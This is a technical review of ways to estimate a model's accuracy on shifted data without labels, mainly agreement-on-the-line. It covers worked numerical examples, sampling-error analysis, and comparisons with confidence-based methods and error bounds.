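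On a newer legal test, described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some pairs of models share wrong answers much more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. The rate ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

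More accurate models agree more often simply because they are right more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. For two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on questions with $K$ options, independent errors would give an agreement of

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{K-1}.$$

Their measure, CAPA, is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most there could be:

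$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option to compute both $c_{\text{obs}}$ and $c_{\text{exp}}$.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, similarity ($\kappa$) rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

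The estimate's error depends on how $\kappa$ changes under the shift, so a high $\kappa$ alone doesn't make the estimate wrong. The following example reuses the two models whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, with a slope of 0.94, but with ten-option questions and assuming the same $\kappa$ on both datasets. The last column applies the earlier relation between the ID and OOD gaps to the pair's agreement.

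| $\kappa$ on both datasets | ID agreement | OOD agreement | Estimated OOD accuracy (true value 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 38% | 55% |
| 0.44 | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| 0.70 | 89% | 81% | 70% |

The more alike the models are, the higher the estimate. For the estimate to be the correct 60%, $\kappa$ would have to fall from 0.44 to 0.36 in the middle row and from 0.70 to 0.58 in the last row. If newer models share more errors and still share them on unfamiliar data, the method will overestimate their accuracy. None of these studies compares $\kappa$ before and after a distribution shift, so they give a reason for concern but don't show that the method fails on recent models.

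Similar evidence comes from a task without right answers. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. They compared the top fifth of each ranking and subtracted the overlap expected from sentence position and length alone. The remaining overlap was 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. In a document where each model picks 14 sentences, that is about 0.8 and 2.5 more shared sentences than expected. For comparison, two human readers had an overlap of 0.040.

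Agreement also rose with model size, from 0.041 for two small models to 0.164 for two models in the largest class. The study can't separate the effect of size from that of age, because the 2024 group had no top-end models and half of the 2026 group were top-end. Four OpenAI models released after the main analysis showed no further rise from one release to the next, though they span only a few months. Because there is no correct choice of sentences, the study measures shared preferences, which may or may not come with shared mistakes.

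The same study suggests that rewording a prompt adds little diversity. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same prompt twice, the overlap between its two answers was 0.272. With a paraphrased prompt, it was only slightly lower, at 0.248. The answers changed much more when the prompt asked what readers would highlight instead of what was important, but that is a different task.

### Estimating reliability from answer patterns

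Agreement can also give accuracy estimates without fitting a line, under stronger assumptions about errors. Rozza and colleagues treat a group of models as jurors of unknown reliability. They assume that the models err independently and that each question has a hidden correct answer. Model $i$ gives this answer with probability $\pi_i$ and otherwise picks one of the other candidate answers at random.

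Under these assumptions, three models are enough to work out the reliabilities. With $K$ options, the agreement $A_{ij}$ of models $i$ and $j$ satisfies

$$A_{ij} - \frac{1}{K} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(\pi_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)\left(\pi_j - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

Three models give three such equations with three unknowns, and solving them yields

$$\left(\pi_1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2 = \frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{(A_{12} - 1/K)(A_{13} - 1/K)}{A_{23} - 1/K}.$$

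For example, if models with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% answer four-option questions independently, their pairwise agreements are 58%, 51% and 46%. The formula recovers the 80% from these three agreements alone, assuming the models do better than guessing.

Rozza and colleagues estimate each model's reliability by expectation maximisation, without using known correct answers. The procedure first uses the current reliabilities to calculate how likely each candidate answer is to be correct. It then sets each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers that model gave, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

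The method was meant to weight the models' votes, and it worked well for this. Nine models with up to 3 billion parameters answered 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice. The jury weighted by this method got 76.9% right, compared with 75.0% for the best single model and 76.2% for a jury with weights based on correct answers.

Estimating accuracy itself is harder, because shared mistakes increase agreement and so inflate the estimates. If each pair in the example agreed ten percentage points more often, the formula would give accuracies of about 86%, 78% and 69% instead of 80%, 70% and 60%. Rozza and colleagues found this kind of bias in two related methods they ran on the multiple-choice questions. Both methods ranked the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between estimated and true accuracies. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, one by 14 points on average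 and the other by 10.

The independence assumption failed on their data. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 10 to 12 points more often than independent errors would produce. Models with different pretraining lineages shared at least as many mistakes as models with the same lineage. The researchers tried extending the model to include a tempting wrong answer that several jurors might choose at once, but this slightly lowered the jury's accuracy.

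The jury model needs no labelled ID data and no stable relation between two datasets, so a team could fit it directly to the new data. Agreement-on-the-line needs both, but it allows for shared mistakes as long as the gap between accuracy and agreement scales with the slope of the line. A team can measure that gap before the shift with the labelled ID data. The jury model includes no such measurement, and Rozza and colleagues didn't test it under a distribution shift.

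## Computing the estimate

ALine-S and ALine-D both start from the answers of at least three models to the ID validation examples and the unlabelled OOD examples. As Baek and colleagues describe it, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Calculate each model's ID accuracy.
2. For every pair of models, calculate the agreement on the ID examples and the agreement on the OOD examples.
3. Apply the probit transform to all of these accuracies and agreements.
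4. Plot one point per pair, with ID agreement on the horizontal axis and OOD agreement on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line.
5. Estimate each model's OOD accuracy, either by putting its ID accuracy through the line (ALine-S) or by solving a set of equations, one per pair (ALine-D).
6. Reverse the probit transform to turn the estimates back into percentages.

The fit in step 4 is ordinary least squares. It picks the slope $\hat a$ and intercept $\hat b$ that minimise

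$$\sum_{i<j}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{OOD}}(h_i,h_j)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{ID}}(h_i,h_j)) - b\right]^2.$$

An ensemble of $n$ models has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so three models give three points and ten give 45. Only step 1 needs labels. Baek and colleagues measured ID agreement on the same validation examples as ID accuracy, but a team with plenty of unlabelled ID text could also use it in step 2 to estimate ID agreement more precisely.

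### Agreement for answer spans

For answer spans, Baek and colleagues treat one model's answers as the reference, score the other model's answers against them, then swap the roles and average:

$$\text{Agr}_{F_1}(h,h') = \frac{F_1(h,h') + F_1(h',h)}{2}.$$

Their paper misprints the second term as "F2". With the word-overlap F1 used for SQuAD, the two terms are equal, because swapping the prediction and the reference only exchanges precision and recall. Averaging them changes the result only for scores that treat the reference differently from the prediction.

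To estimate exact match instead of F1, a team should count identical spans.

Accuracy and agreement still differ when a question has several reference answers. The SQuAD script keeps the best score across the references, whereas agreement compares a model's answer with just one other answer. Extra references therefore raise measured accuracy but leave agreement unchanged. If the ID set has three references per question, the method estimates the OOD score a model would get with a similar number of references per question.

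### ALine-S and ALine-D

ALine-S treats the agreement line as if it were the accuracy line. For a model $h$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}_{\text{OOD}}(h) = \Phi\left(\hat a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(h)) + \hat b\right).$$

Two models with the same ID accuracy always get the same estimate, even if one of them agrees with the rest of the ensemble far more often on the OOD data. ALine-D makes use of such differences. Its equation comes from averaging the accuracy line over two models $h$ and $h'$:

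$$\frac{z_h + z_{h'}}{2} = a \cdot \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(h'))}{2} + b.$$

Here $z_h$ stands for $\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(h))$, the unknown OOD accuracy on the probit scale. The agreement line has the same slope and intercept, so for this pair

$$b = \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{OOD}}(h,h')) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{ID}}(h,h')).$$

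Substituting this for $b$ gives

$$\frac{z_h + z_{h'}}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{OOD}}(h,h')) + a\left[\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(h'))}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{ID}}(h,h'))\right].$$

The team can calculate everything on the right side of the equation, using the fitted slope $\hat a$ for $a$. In words, the pair's average OOD accuracy is its OOD agreement plus a correction for the gap between accuracy and agreement measured on ID data. Baek and colleagues checked this equation on pairs drawn from 467 CIFAR-10 networks. The corrected agreement was close to the pair's true average OOD accuracy, however large the gap had been before the correction.

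Two models give one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution. Three models give three equations with three unknowns. Four or more give more equations than unknowns, and no values of $z$ satisfy them all exactly, so ALine-D picks the values with the smallest total squared error. ALine-S also needs at least three models, because two give only one agreement point, which isn't enough to determine a line.

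The equations can't determine the accuracies if a team has checkpoints from only two training runs and, to avoid comparing near-copies, uses only pairs with one checkpoint from each run. Adding a constant to every $z$ in the first run and subtracting it from every $z$ in the second leaves all the pair averages unchanged. Having at least three runs avoids this problem.

When ALine-D uses every pair, one can write its solution as a correction to ALine-S. Let $r_{ij}$ be the vertical distance of a pair's point above the fitted agreement line. The right-hand side of the pair's equation is then the average of the two ALine-S values plus $r_{ij}$. Because the distances from a least-squares line add up to zero, the solution simplifies to

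$$z_i^{\text{D}} = z_i^{\text{S}} + \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_{j\neq i} r_{ij}.$$

ALine-D gives a model a higher estimate than ALine-S does if the model's pairs mostly lie above the line, and a lower one if they mostly lie below. These corrections cancel out over the ensemble, so the two algorithms' estimates always have the same average on the probit scale. ALine-D can therefore improve the comparison between models, but if the whole agreement line is too high, its estimates are too high by the same amount on average.

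The same is true of an error in the intercept alone, which the theory of Lee and colleagues allows. $\hat b$ doesn't appear in the ALine-D equation, but the intercept still affects the estimate through the level of the OOD agreements.

### A worked example

Take three invented models, A, B and C, with ID accuracies of 80%, 84% and 88%. On the probit scale these are 0.842, 0.994 and 1.175. The pairs agree as follows:

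| Pair | ID agreement | Probit | OOD agreement | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 82% | 0.915 | 70% | 0.524 |
| A and C | 84% | 0.994 | 72% | 0.583 |
| B and C | 87% | 1.126 | 76% | 0.706 |

The least-squares line through these three points has a slope of about 0.87 and an intercept of about −0.28. For model A, ALine-S gives 0.870 × 0.842 − 0.276 = 0.456, which corresponds to an accuracy of 67.6%. The estimates for B and C are 72.2% and 77.2%.

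For ALine-D, the right-hand side for A and B is 0.524 + 0.87 × (0.918 − 0.915) = 0.527, where 0.918 is the average of their ID accuracies on the probit scale. The other two pairs give 0.595 and 0.670. With three models, each model's probit-scale estimate is the sum of the values for the two pairs that include it, minus the value for the third pair. For A this is 0.527 + 0.595 − 0.670, or about 0.451 using unrounded values, which corresponds to 67.4%. The estimates for B and C are 72.6% and 77.0%. The two algorithms differ by less than half a percentage point because all three pairs lie close to the line.

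*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fits the line on the probit scale, but its appendix omits the transform from the formula for ALine-S, which it writes as $\hat a \cdot \text{Acc}_{\text{ID}} + \hat b$. The 2022 paper includes the transform. Code that followed the 2024 formula literally would give model A an OOD accuracy of 0.870 × 0.80 − 0.276, or 42%, instead of 67.6%. The omission is probably only in the write-up, since the paper's reported errors for ALine-S are much too small for the code to contain the same mistake.

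### The same models with too little diversity

Now suppose the three models have the same ID accuracies but come from an ensemble whose members make mostly the same mistakes. Their agreements are much higher and hardly fall on the OOD data:

| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 94% | 93% |
| A and C | 91% | 89.5% |
| B and C | 95% | 94% |

The line now has a slope of about 1.00 and an intercept of about −0.08, so it runs just below the diagonal. The estimates rise accordingly:

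| Model | ID accuracy | ALine-S, diverse | ALine-D, diverse | ALine-S, too alike | ALine-D, too alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 67.6% | 67.4% | 77.5% | 77.8% |
| B | 84% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| C | 88% | 77.2% | 77.0% | 86.2% | 85.9% |

The ALine-S estimates are 9 to 10 points higher than before, although the models' ID accuracy hasn't changed. If the models' true OOD accuracies are close to the first set of estimates, a team with the second ensemble would believe it had lost two or three points when it had lost eleven or twelve. ALine-D doesn't help, because it has the same average as ALine-S on the probit scale. The team can't detect the error from the quality of the fit either, because R² is above 0.99 for both lines. It has to prevent the error when it builds the ensemble, by giving every run a new random head.

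### Choosing between the two algorithms

Baek and colleagues recommend ALine-D. Its average error was smaller than ALine-S's on nine of their ten image shifts and equal on the tenth. The difference was mostly below one point, but on Camelyon17, where accuracy doesn't follow a line, ALine-D was off by 5.47 points and ALine-S by 8.31. Baek and colleagues leave the reason for ALine-D's advantage to further study. Part of the reason may be that the pair equation holds whenever the shift scales the gap between accuracy and agreement by the slope $a$. This can happen even with models that lie off the accuracy line, for which ALine-S is necessarily wrong.

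ALine-D's advantage disappears for fine-tuned models. In the main comparison by Mehra and colleagues, ALine-S had the smaller error on 12 of 16 shifts. On satellite images, its error was 7.29% of the true accuracy, compared with 14.26% for ALine-D. Each algorithm did better on three of the six text shifts. The largest text difference was on Amazon reviews, where ALine-D was off by 3.61% and ALine-S by 4.93%.

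Both results are compatible with the correction formula above. If a model's pairs lie above the line because the model performs unusually well on the new data, the correction improves its estimate. If they lie above it because of noise or because the model shares mistakes with several others, the correction makes the estimate worse. A team can calculate the estimate both with and without the correction. If the two differ by several points for some model, its pairs don't follow the common line, and the team should look at that model more closely.

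### Sampling error

Accuracy and agreement are measured on a limited number of examples, so both have sampling error. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues drew a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for proportions, around each model's accuracy. For a model that is right on 800 of 1,000 examples, the interval runs from about 77% to 82%. Error in ID accuracy also carries over to the OOD estimate. With 1,000 labelled examples, the standard error of model A's ID accuracy is 1.3 points, which becomes about 1.4 points in its OOD estimate even if the line is perfect.

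Agreement has a further problem, because the probit scale is very steep near 100%. Going from 80% to 81% is a step of 0.04 on that scale, while going from 98% to 99% is a step of 0.27. High agreements have smaller errors in percentage points, but the steepness more than cancels this out. With 1,000 examples, the standard errors are:

| True agreement | Standard error, points | Standard error, probit scale |
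|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.040 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 0.045 |
| 95% | 0.7 | 0.067 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 0.118 |

The pairs that agree most are the noisiest points on the plot, yet the least-squares fit gives every pair the same weight. If two models agree on every example, the transformed value is infinite and the fit fails. The team must then leave out the pair or use more examples. For F1 overlap, the standard errors are upper limits, because partial credit makes question scores vary less than right-or-wrong scores would.

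Noise in the two kinds of agreement affects the line differently. Errors in OOD agreement move points up or down, which makes the slope uncertain but doesn't push it in a particular direction. Errors in ID agreement move points sideways. They stretch the cloud horizontally without stretching it vertically, so the fitted line tends to be too flat. If $V$ is the true variance of the ID agreements on the probit scale and $\sigma^2$ the variance of their errors, the slope shrinks on average to about

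$$a \cdot \frac{V}{V+\sigma^2}.$$

In the first worked example, $V$ is about 0.0076. With 1,000 ID examples, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.0023, which would reduce a slope of 0.87 to 0.67. With 10,000 examples, the slope would be 0.84. The true effect is smaller, because this calculation treats the errors of different pairs as independent when they are partly correlated. A sample with many easy examples raises every agreement at once, and a shift shared by all pairs doesn't flatten the line.

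A line that is too flat makes the estimates too close together. It still passes through the middle of the agreement points, so the weakest model's estimate rises and the strongest model's falls. With a slope of 0.67, A's estimate would be 68.8% instead of 67.6%, and C's would be 76.2% instead of 77.2%.

An error in the slope changes the estimate more when the agreements lie far from the accuracies, because the team fits the line to the agreements and then applies it to the accuracies. In the diverse ensemble, the agreements are centred near 84%, close to A's ID accuracy of 80%, so an error of 0.1 in the slope changes A's estimate by about 0.6 points. In the ensemble whose models are too alike, the agreements are centred near 93%, and the same error changes the estimate by two points.

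### Getting enough spread

A narrow range of models makes the slope uncertain even when each agreement is fairly precise. The standard error of the slope is roughly the vertical noise of a point divided by the horizontal spread of all the points, so halving the spread doubles the error. With three pairs spread as in the first example and 1,000 OOD examples, the slope of 0.87 would have a standard error of about 0.28, again treating the errors as independent. With 10,000 OOD examples, about as many as each SQuAD-Shifts set contains, the standard error would be about 0.09. Unlabelled examples are usually easy to collect, so this is one of the easier errors to reduce.

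Stopping the runs at different points widens the range of ID accuracies, and Mehra and colleagues chose their training lengths to spread these accuracies evenly.

Evenness matters because a few extreme models can determine the fit. Yu and colleagues show this effect in a related plot of one method's predicted scores against the true accuracies of image classifiers. R² was 0.91, but the rank correlation was only 0.48, because a handful of models with accuracies below 40% lay far from the others. Likewise, if an agreement line were fitted to nine similar models and one very early checkpoint, its slope would depend mostly on that checkpoint.

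### Resampling models and examples

Statistics software calculates a regression's standard errors as if the points were independent, but these points aren't. In an ensemble of ten models, each model appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so one unusual model shifts nine points together. The 45 pairs therefore contain much less information than 45 independent measurements, and the reported standard errors are usually too small.

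Resampling avoids this assumption. When Baek and colleagues compared the slopes of the accuracy and agreement lines on random subsets of ten models, they captured the variation that comes from the choice of models, but they kept the test examples fixed. A fuller version would vary both:

1. Draw a random subset of the models, or leave out one model at a time if there are only a few.
2. Draw a new set of ID examples and a new set of OOD examples from the existing ones, with replacement and of the same size. Keep all the models' answers to an example together, so that shared mistakes stay shared.
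3. Recalculate the accuracies, the agreements, the line and the estimates.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and look at the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's estimates.

When resampling question-answering data, it is better to draw whole passages than single questions, because questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. Drawing models with replacement is a problem because a model drawn twice agrees with itself on every example. Random subsets of the models avoid this, but a range computed from them describes ensembles of the smaller size and is somewhat too wide for the full ensemble.

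The resampling procedure uses only the stored answers, so it needs no new training or model runs. It measures how much the estimates vary but doesn't correct systematic error. For the ensemble whose models are too similar, every resample would draw from those same models, so the range would be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

### How many models

Baek and colleagues tested how ALine-D's error depends on ensemble size. For each size, they averaged the error over three random draws from their model collections. The sizes ranged from three models to 463 on two CIFAR-10 shifts, and from three to 48 on ImageNetV2.

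The effect of adding models varied by shift. On CIFAR-10.1, the error fell quickly as they added the first models. On ImageNetV2, it fell from about 2.5 points with the smallest sets of models. On images with artificial fog, it was below 1.8 points from the start and didn't fall with more models. They conclude that fewer than 15 models are often enough where agreement-on-the-line holds, and that adding more doesn't always help.

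Some of the remaining error comes from the small size of the test set, and adding models to the ensemble cannot remove it. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so for a model that is right 85% of the time, the measured accuracy that the estimate is compared against has a standard error of 0.8 points.

The result may be too optimistic for fine-tuned models. Three models drawn at random from a collection of many architectures usually differ a lot in accuracy and in their mistakes, but three fine-tunes of one base model may not. With only three models, noise in a single pair also has a large effect on the estimates, because ALine-D multiplies the average distance of a model's pairs from the line by $2(n-1)/(n-2)$. This factor is 4 for three models, 2.25 for ten and close to 2 for large ensembles. About ten to fifteen runs is a reasonable aim, though no one has tested this number on light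 fine-tunes.

Saving checkpoints from one run produces this many models with the least compute, but it is risky for light fine-tuning because all the checkpoints share one starting head. For CIFAR-10.1, Baek and colleagues used a single ResNet18 run of 150 epochs and saved a checkpoint every five, which gave them about 30 models.

A team that needs an estimate for only one model can also fill the ensemble with existing models. In another experiment, Baek and colleagues estimated the accuracy of one newly trained ResNet18 by adding 29 pretrained networks from an earlier study to the ensemble.

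### Computing cost

Nearly all of the computation goes into training and running the models. Ten models tested on 10,000 ID examples and 10,000 OOD examples produce 200,000 answers. Comparing these answers takes 900,000 checks (45 pairs of models on 20,000 examples), which an ordinary computer does in seconds. The final step is to solve 45 equations with ten unknowns.

Linear probes need less compute for inference as well as training, because all the heads use the same features from the base model. Fully fine-tuned models don't share features, so running ten of them takes ten times as much compute as running one. Each LoRA version also has to process every input separately.

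Mehra and colleagues used at most four A6000 graphics cards for any experiment, and a single RTX 8000 for the linear probes. They did 450 language runs to compare ways of building an ensemble, but a single estimate needs far fewer. They also note that the runs are ordinary fine-tuning, whereas some other label-free methods train a separate reference ensemble with a special objective.

The team only needs to train the ensemble once per task. If it later wants to use its question-answering model on legal contracts as well as product reviews, it can run the same ensemble on the contracts and fit a new line, reusing the ID accuracies and agreements it already has.

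## How accurate the estimate is compared with other label-free methods

Most other methods need only one model because they estimate accuracy from its confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted label. A classifier computes a raw score (logit) for each label and converts these scores into probabilities $h_k(x)$ that add up to 1. If these probabilities were right on average, a model with an average confidence of 75% on new data would be right 75% of the time.

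### The rival methods

Average confidence (AC) takes the probabilities at face value:

$$\text{AC}_{\text{OOD}}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in \text{OOD}} \max_k h_k(x).$$

Difference of confidences, in a version called DOC-Feat, starts from ID accuracy and subtracts the fall in confidence:

$$\text{DOC}(h) = \text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(h) - \left[\text{AC}_{\text{ID}}(h) - \text{AC}_{\text{OOD}}(h)\right].$$

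Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) give the formula in this form in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*. In their appendix, Baek and colleagues print the bracket with the opposite sign, which would raise the estimate when confidence falls.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts confident answers. It scores each input by $s(x) = \sum_k h_k(x)\log h_k(x)$, which is highest when all the probability is on one label. It then sets a threshold $t$ so that the share of ID validation examples above $t$ equals the model's ID accuracy. The estimate is the share of OOD examples above the same threshold:

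$$\text{ATC}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in \text{OOD}} \mathbf{1}\{s(x) > t\}.$$

For a model with 80% ID accuracy and average confidence of 85% on ID data and 75% on OOD data, AC estimates OOD accuracy at 75% and DOC-Feat at 70%. ATC uses the threshold that 80% of the ID examples exceed, so if 65% of the OOD examples exceed it, ATC's estimate is 65%.

Two other methods also use a second model. Raw agreement takes the rate at which two models agree on OOD inputs as their average OOD accuracy, without fitting a line. ProjNorm trains a reference model on the OOD inputs, using the original model's answers as labels, and measures the distance between the two models. A large distance suggests low accuracy but doesn't give the percentage of correct answers.

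### Temperature scaling and confidence in answer spans

Neural networks are often overconfident, so researchers usually apply temperature scaling before using the confidence formulas. This multiplies all of a model's logits by one positive number, chosen so that the probabilities best fit the correct labels in the ID validation data. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top label has a probability of 67%. A multiplier of 0.5 lowers this to 51%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

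A multiplier that works on ID data may not work on OOD data. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports calibration errors for two Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) used as text classifiers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among examples with similar confidence. After fine-tuning, it was 0.02 to 0.04 on ID data but 0.08 to 0.17 when the domain changed. AC's error can't exceed the calibration error, but it could reach 17 points on such data.

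Mehra and colleagues calculate the confidence in an answer span by multiplying the probabilities of its start and end, so a start with 80% and an end with 70% give a confidence of 56%. They fit separate temperatures for the start and the end. Multiplying the probabilities in effect treats question answering as a choice among all pairs of positions. In nearly half of the 22,500 pairs in a 150-token passage, the end comes before the start, so some of the probability can go to impossible answers.

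The product estimates the probability that one exact span is correct. It has no natural equivalent for F1, so the confidence methods estimated exact match instead.

### The 2024 comparison

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* compares these methods on mixed ensembles of GPT, OPT and Llama models with random heads. The table gives the MAPE for the six text shifts.

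| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | Raw agreement | ATC | AC | DOC-Feat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → Reddit | 3.61 | 3.48 | 26.56 | 19.06 | 30.94 | 9.18 |
| SQuAD → Amazon | 3.61 | 4.93 | 26.46 | 24.35 | 34.93 | 7.31 |
| SQuAD → New York Times | 1.64 | 1.75 | 23.46 | 4.01 | 25.96 | 2.80 |
| SQuAD → new Wikipedia | 6.33 | 6.58 | 25.24 | 5.18 | 25.96 | 7.50 |
| MNLI → MNLI-Mismatched | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 12.00 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
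| MNLI → SNLI | 2.90 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 6.30 | 3.80 | 8.40 |

Averaged over the six shifts, the error is about 3% for ALine-D, 6% for DOC-Feat and 12% for ATC. ALine's advantage is clearest on Reddit and Amazon, where scores fall most. Mehra and colleagues write that the next best confidence method had errors up to 20% higher on question answering. ALine-D and ATC differ by roughly that much on Amazon, but the next best method there was DOC-Feat, whose error was only 3.7 percentage points higher than ALine-D's.

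AC and raw agreement are off by about 25% even on the new Wikipedia questions, whose text hardly differs from the fine-tuning data. Confidence and agreement must therefore already be far from the true score on ID data, which helps explain why both methods have large errors. DOC-Feat and ALine measure this gap on the labelled validation set and correct for it, which reduces the error to 6–8%.

On natural language inference, raw agreement needs much less correction. It matches ALine-D on MNLI-Mismatched and beats it on SNLI. ALine-S is slightly better than both on each dataset, but the improvement gives little reason to fit a line in these two cases.

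Mehra and colleagues also tested ten image shifts with CLIP probes. Across all 16 shifts, ALine-S had a smaller error than every rival method on 13, and ALine-D did on ten. The clearest exception was ImageNetV2, where ATC was off by 3.02% and both versions of ALine were off by more than 8%.

ALine-D's lead over ATC was much smaller for the image networks tested in 2022. On the eight shifts where Baek and colleagues found a strong line, ALine-D was off by 1.5 percentage points on average and ATC by 1.9. DOC-Feat did worse than ATC here, with an average error of 4.7 points, but better on most of the text shifts.

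### ProjNorm

ProjNorm doesn't produce an accuracy estimate, so Mehra and colleagues compared how strongly each method's output correlates with the true OOD score across the language models. The correlation for ALine-D was 0.98 on both Amazon and Reddit, compared with 0.64 on Amazon and 0.79 on Reddit for ProjNorm.

A high correlation between ALine-D's estimates and the true OOD scores is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. When accuracy-on-the-line holds, ID scores alone correlate strongly with OOD scores, and ALine-D uses ID scores while ProjNorm doesn't. The correlation could also be high even if every estimate were ten points too high.

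ProjNorm did much better in an earlier test, in which Baek and colleagues applied both methods to one ResNet18 on many corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. The R² was 0.974 for ALine-D and 0.973 for ProjNorm. The models in the 2024 test had different architectures and sizes, which may make distances between them hard to compare.

### How fair the comparison is

The comparison lacks the simplest baseline, which is to assume that the score doesn't change. This baseline would fail on Reddit and Amazon but do well on MNLI-Mismatched, where accuracy hardly drops. It might also do well on new Wikipedia articles, where the leaderboard models of 2020 lost only 1.5 F1 points on average, about 2% of a score of 80. If the fine-tuned models lost a similar share, their ID scores would have been better estimates than any method in the table produced.

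ATC's 12% error on MNLI-Mismatched is hard to explain. ATC's threshold is set to reproduce the ID accuracy, so its estimate should be nearly right on data that hardly differ from the ID data. AC and DOC-Feat use the same probabilities and are off by less than 1%. Mehra and colleagues don't comment on this. If the error comes from a mistake in how they computed ATC, its other text results may be unreliable too.

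The scoring may also favour ALine on question answering. The confidence methods estimated exact match, while ALine can estimate either exact match or F1, and it is unclear from the paper which one its table uses for ALine. Exact match is never higher than F1, so the same error in points is a larger percentage of exact match. If F1 is 60 and exact match is 45, a three-point error is 5% of F1 and 6.7% of exact match. This could explain DOC-Feat's slightly larger error on new Wikipedia, but on Amazon F1 would have to be about twice the exact match to explain the whole difference.

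Percentage errors also give weak models more influence on the average, and the ensembles deliberately include some models whose training was stopped early. Baek and colleagues found that ATC was particularly inaccurate for weak image models, while ALine-D did equally well on weak and strong ones. A team that wants an estimate only for its best model may therefore see a smaller difference between the methods.

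For each confidence method, Mehra and colleagues computed the estimate with and without temperature scaling and reported the one with the lower error. This favoured the confidence methods over agreement-on-the-line, because a team without OOD labels couldn't tell which estimate had the lower error.

The main comparison leaves out shifts whose agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less, and ATC usually did better than ALine on those shifts. They were all image shifts, so the text results are unaffected. The overall count of 13 wins in 16 covers only cases in which the agreement line looked reliable.

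### Upper bounds on the error

An estimate can be close on average and still be too high for the model that a team wants to use. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead calculate a limit that the OOD error should rarely exceed. For two models $h$ and $h'$, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

$$\Delta(h,h') = \text{Dis}_{\text{OOD}}(h,h') - \text{Dis}_{\text{ID}}(h,h'),$$

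where Dis is the share of inputs on which the models give different answers. If $h'$ were always right, $\Delta$ would be exactly the increase in $h$'s error.

Without labels, nobody can build such an $h'$. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic, a simple linear classifier that agrees with $h$ as much as possible on ID data and disagrees with it as much as possible on OOD data. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the one for the true labels. The argument is that training pushes the critic to make $h$ look bad, whereas the true labels don't depend on $h$. Under this assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

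$$\text{Err}_{\text{OOD}}(h) \le \text{Err}_{\text{ID}}(h) + \Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{ID}} + 4n_{\text{OOD}})\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{ID}}\,n_{\text{OOD}}}}.$$

The last term allows for sampling error. Suppose $h$ has an ID error of 20%, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of ID inputs and 35% of OOD inputs. With 10,000 examples of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling term is 3.4 points. The OOD error is then at most 53.4%, so accuracy is at least 46.6%.

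Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table excludes models trained to hide the differences between ID and OOD data, because that training makes the assumption less plausible.

| Method | Average error (points) | Cases in which the true error stayed within the predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.6 | 12% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% |
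| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Bound, critic trained on features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Bound, critic trained on logits | 15.0 | 99% |
| Same, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

ATC was the most accurate of these methods on average, but it was too optimistic in 70% of cases. The bounds were almost never too optimistic, but they were much too pessimistic on average. The study did not include ALine or any language models.

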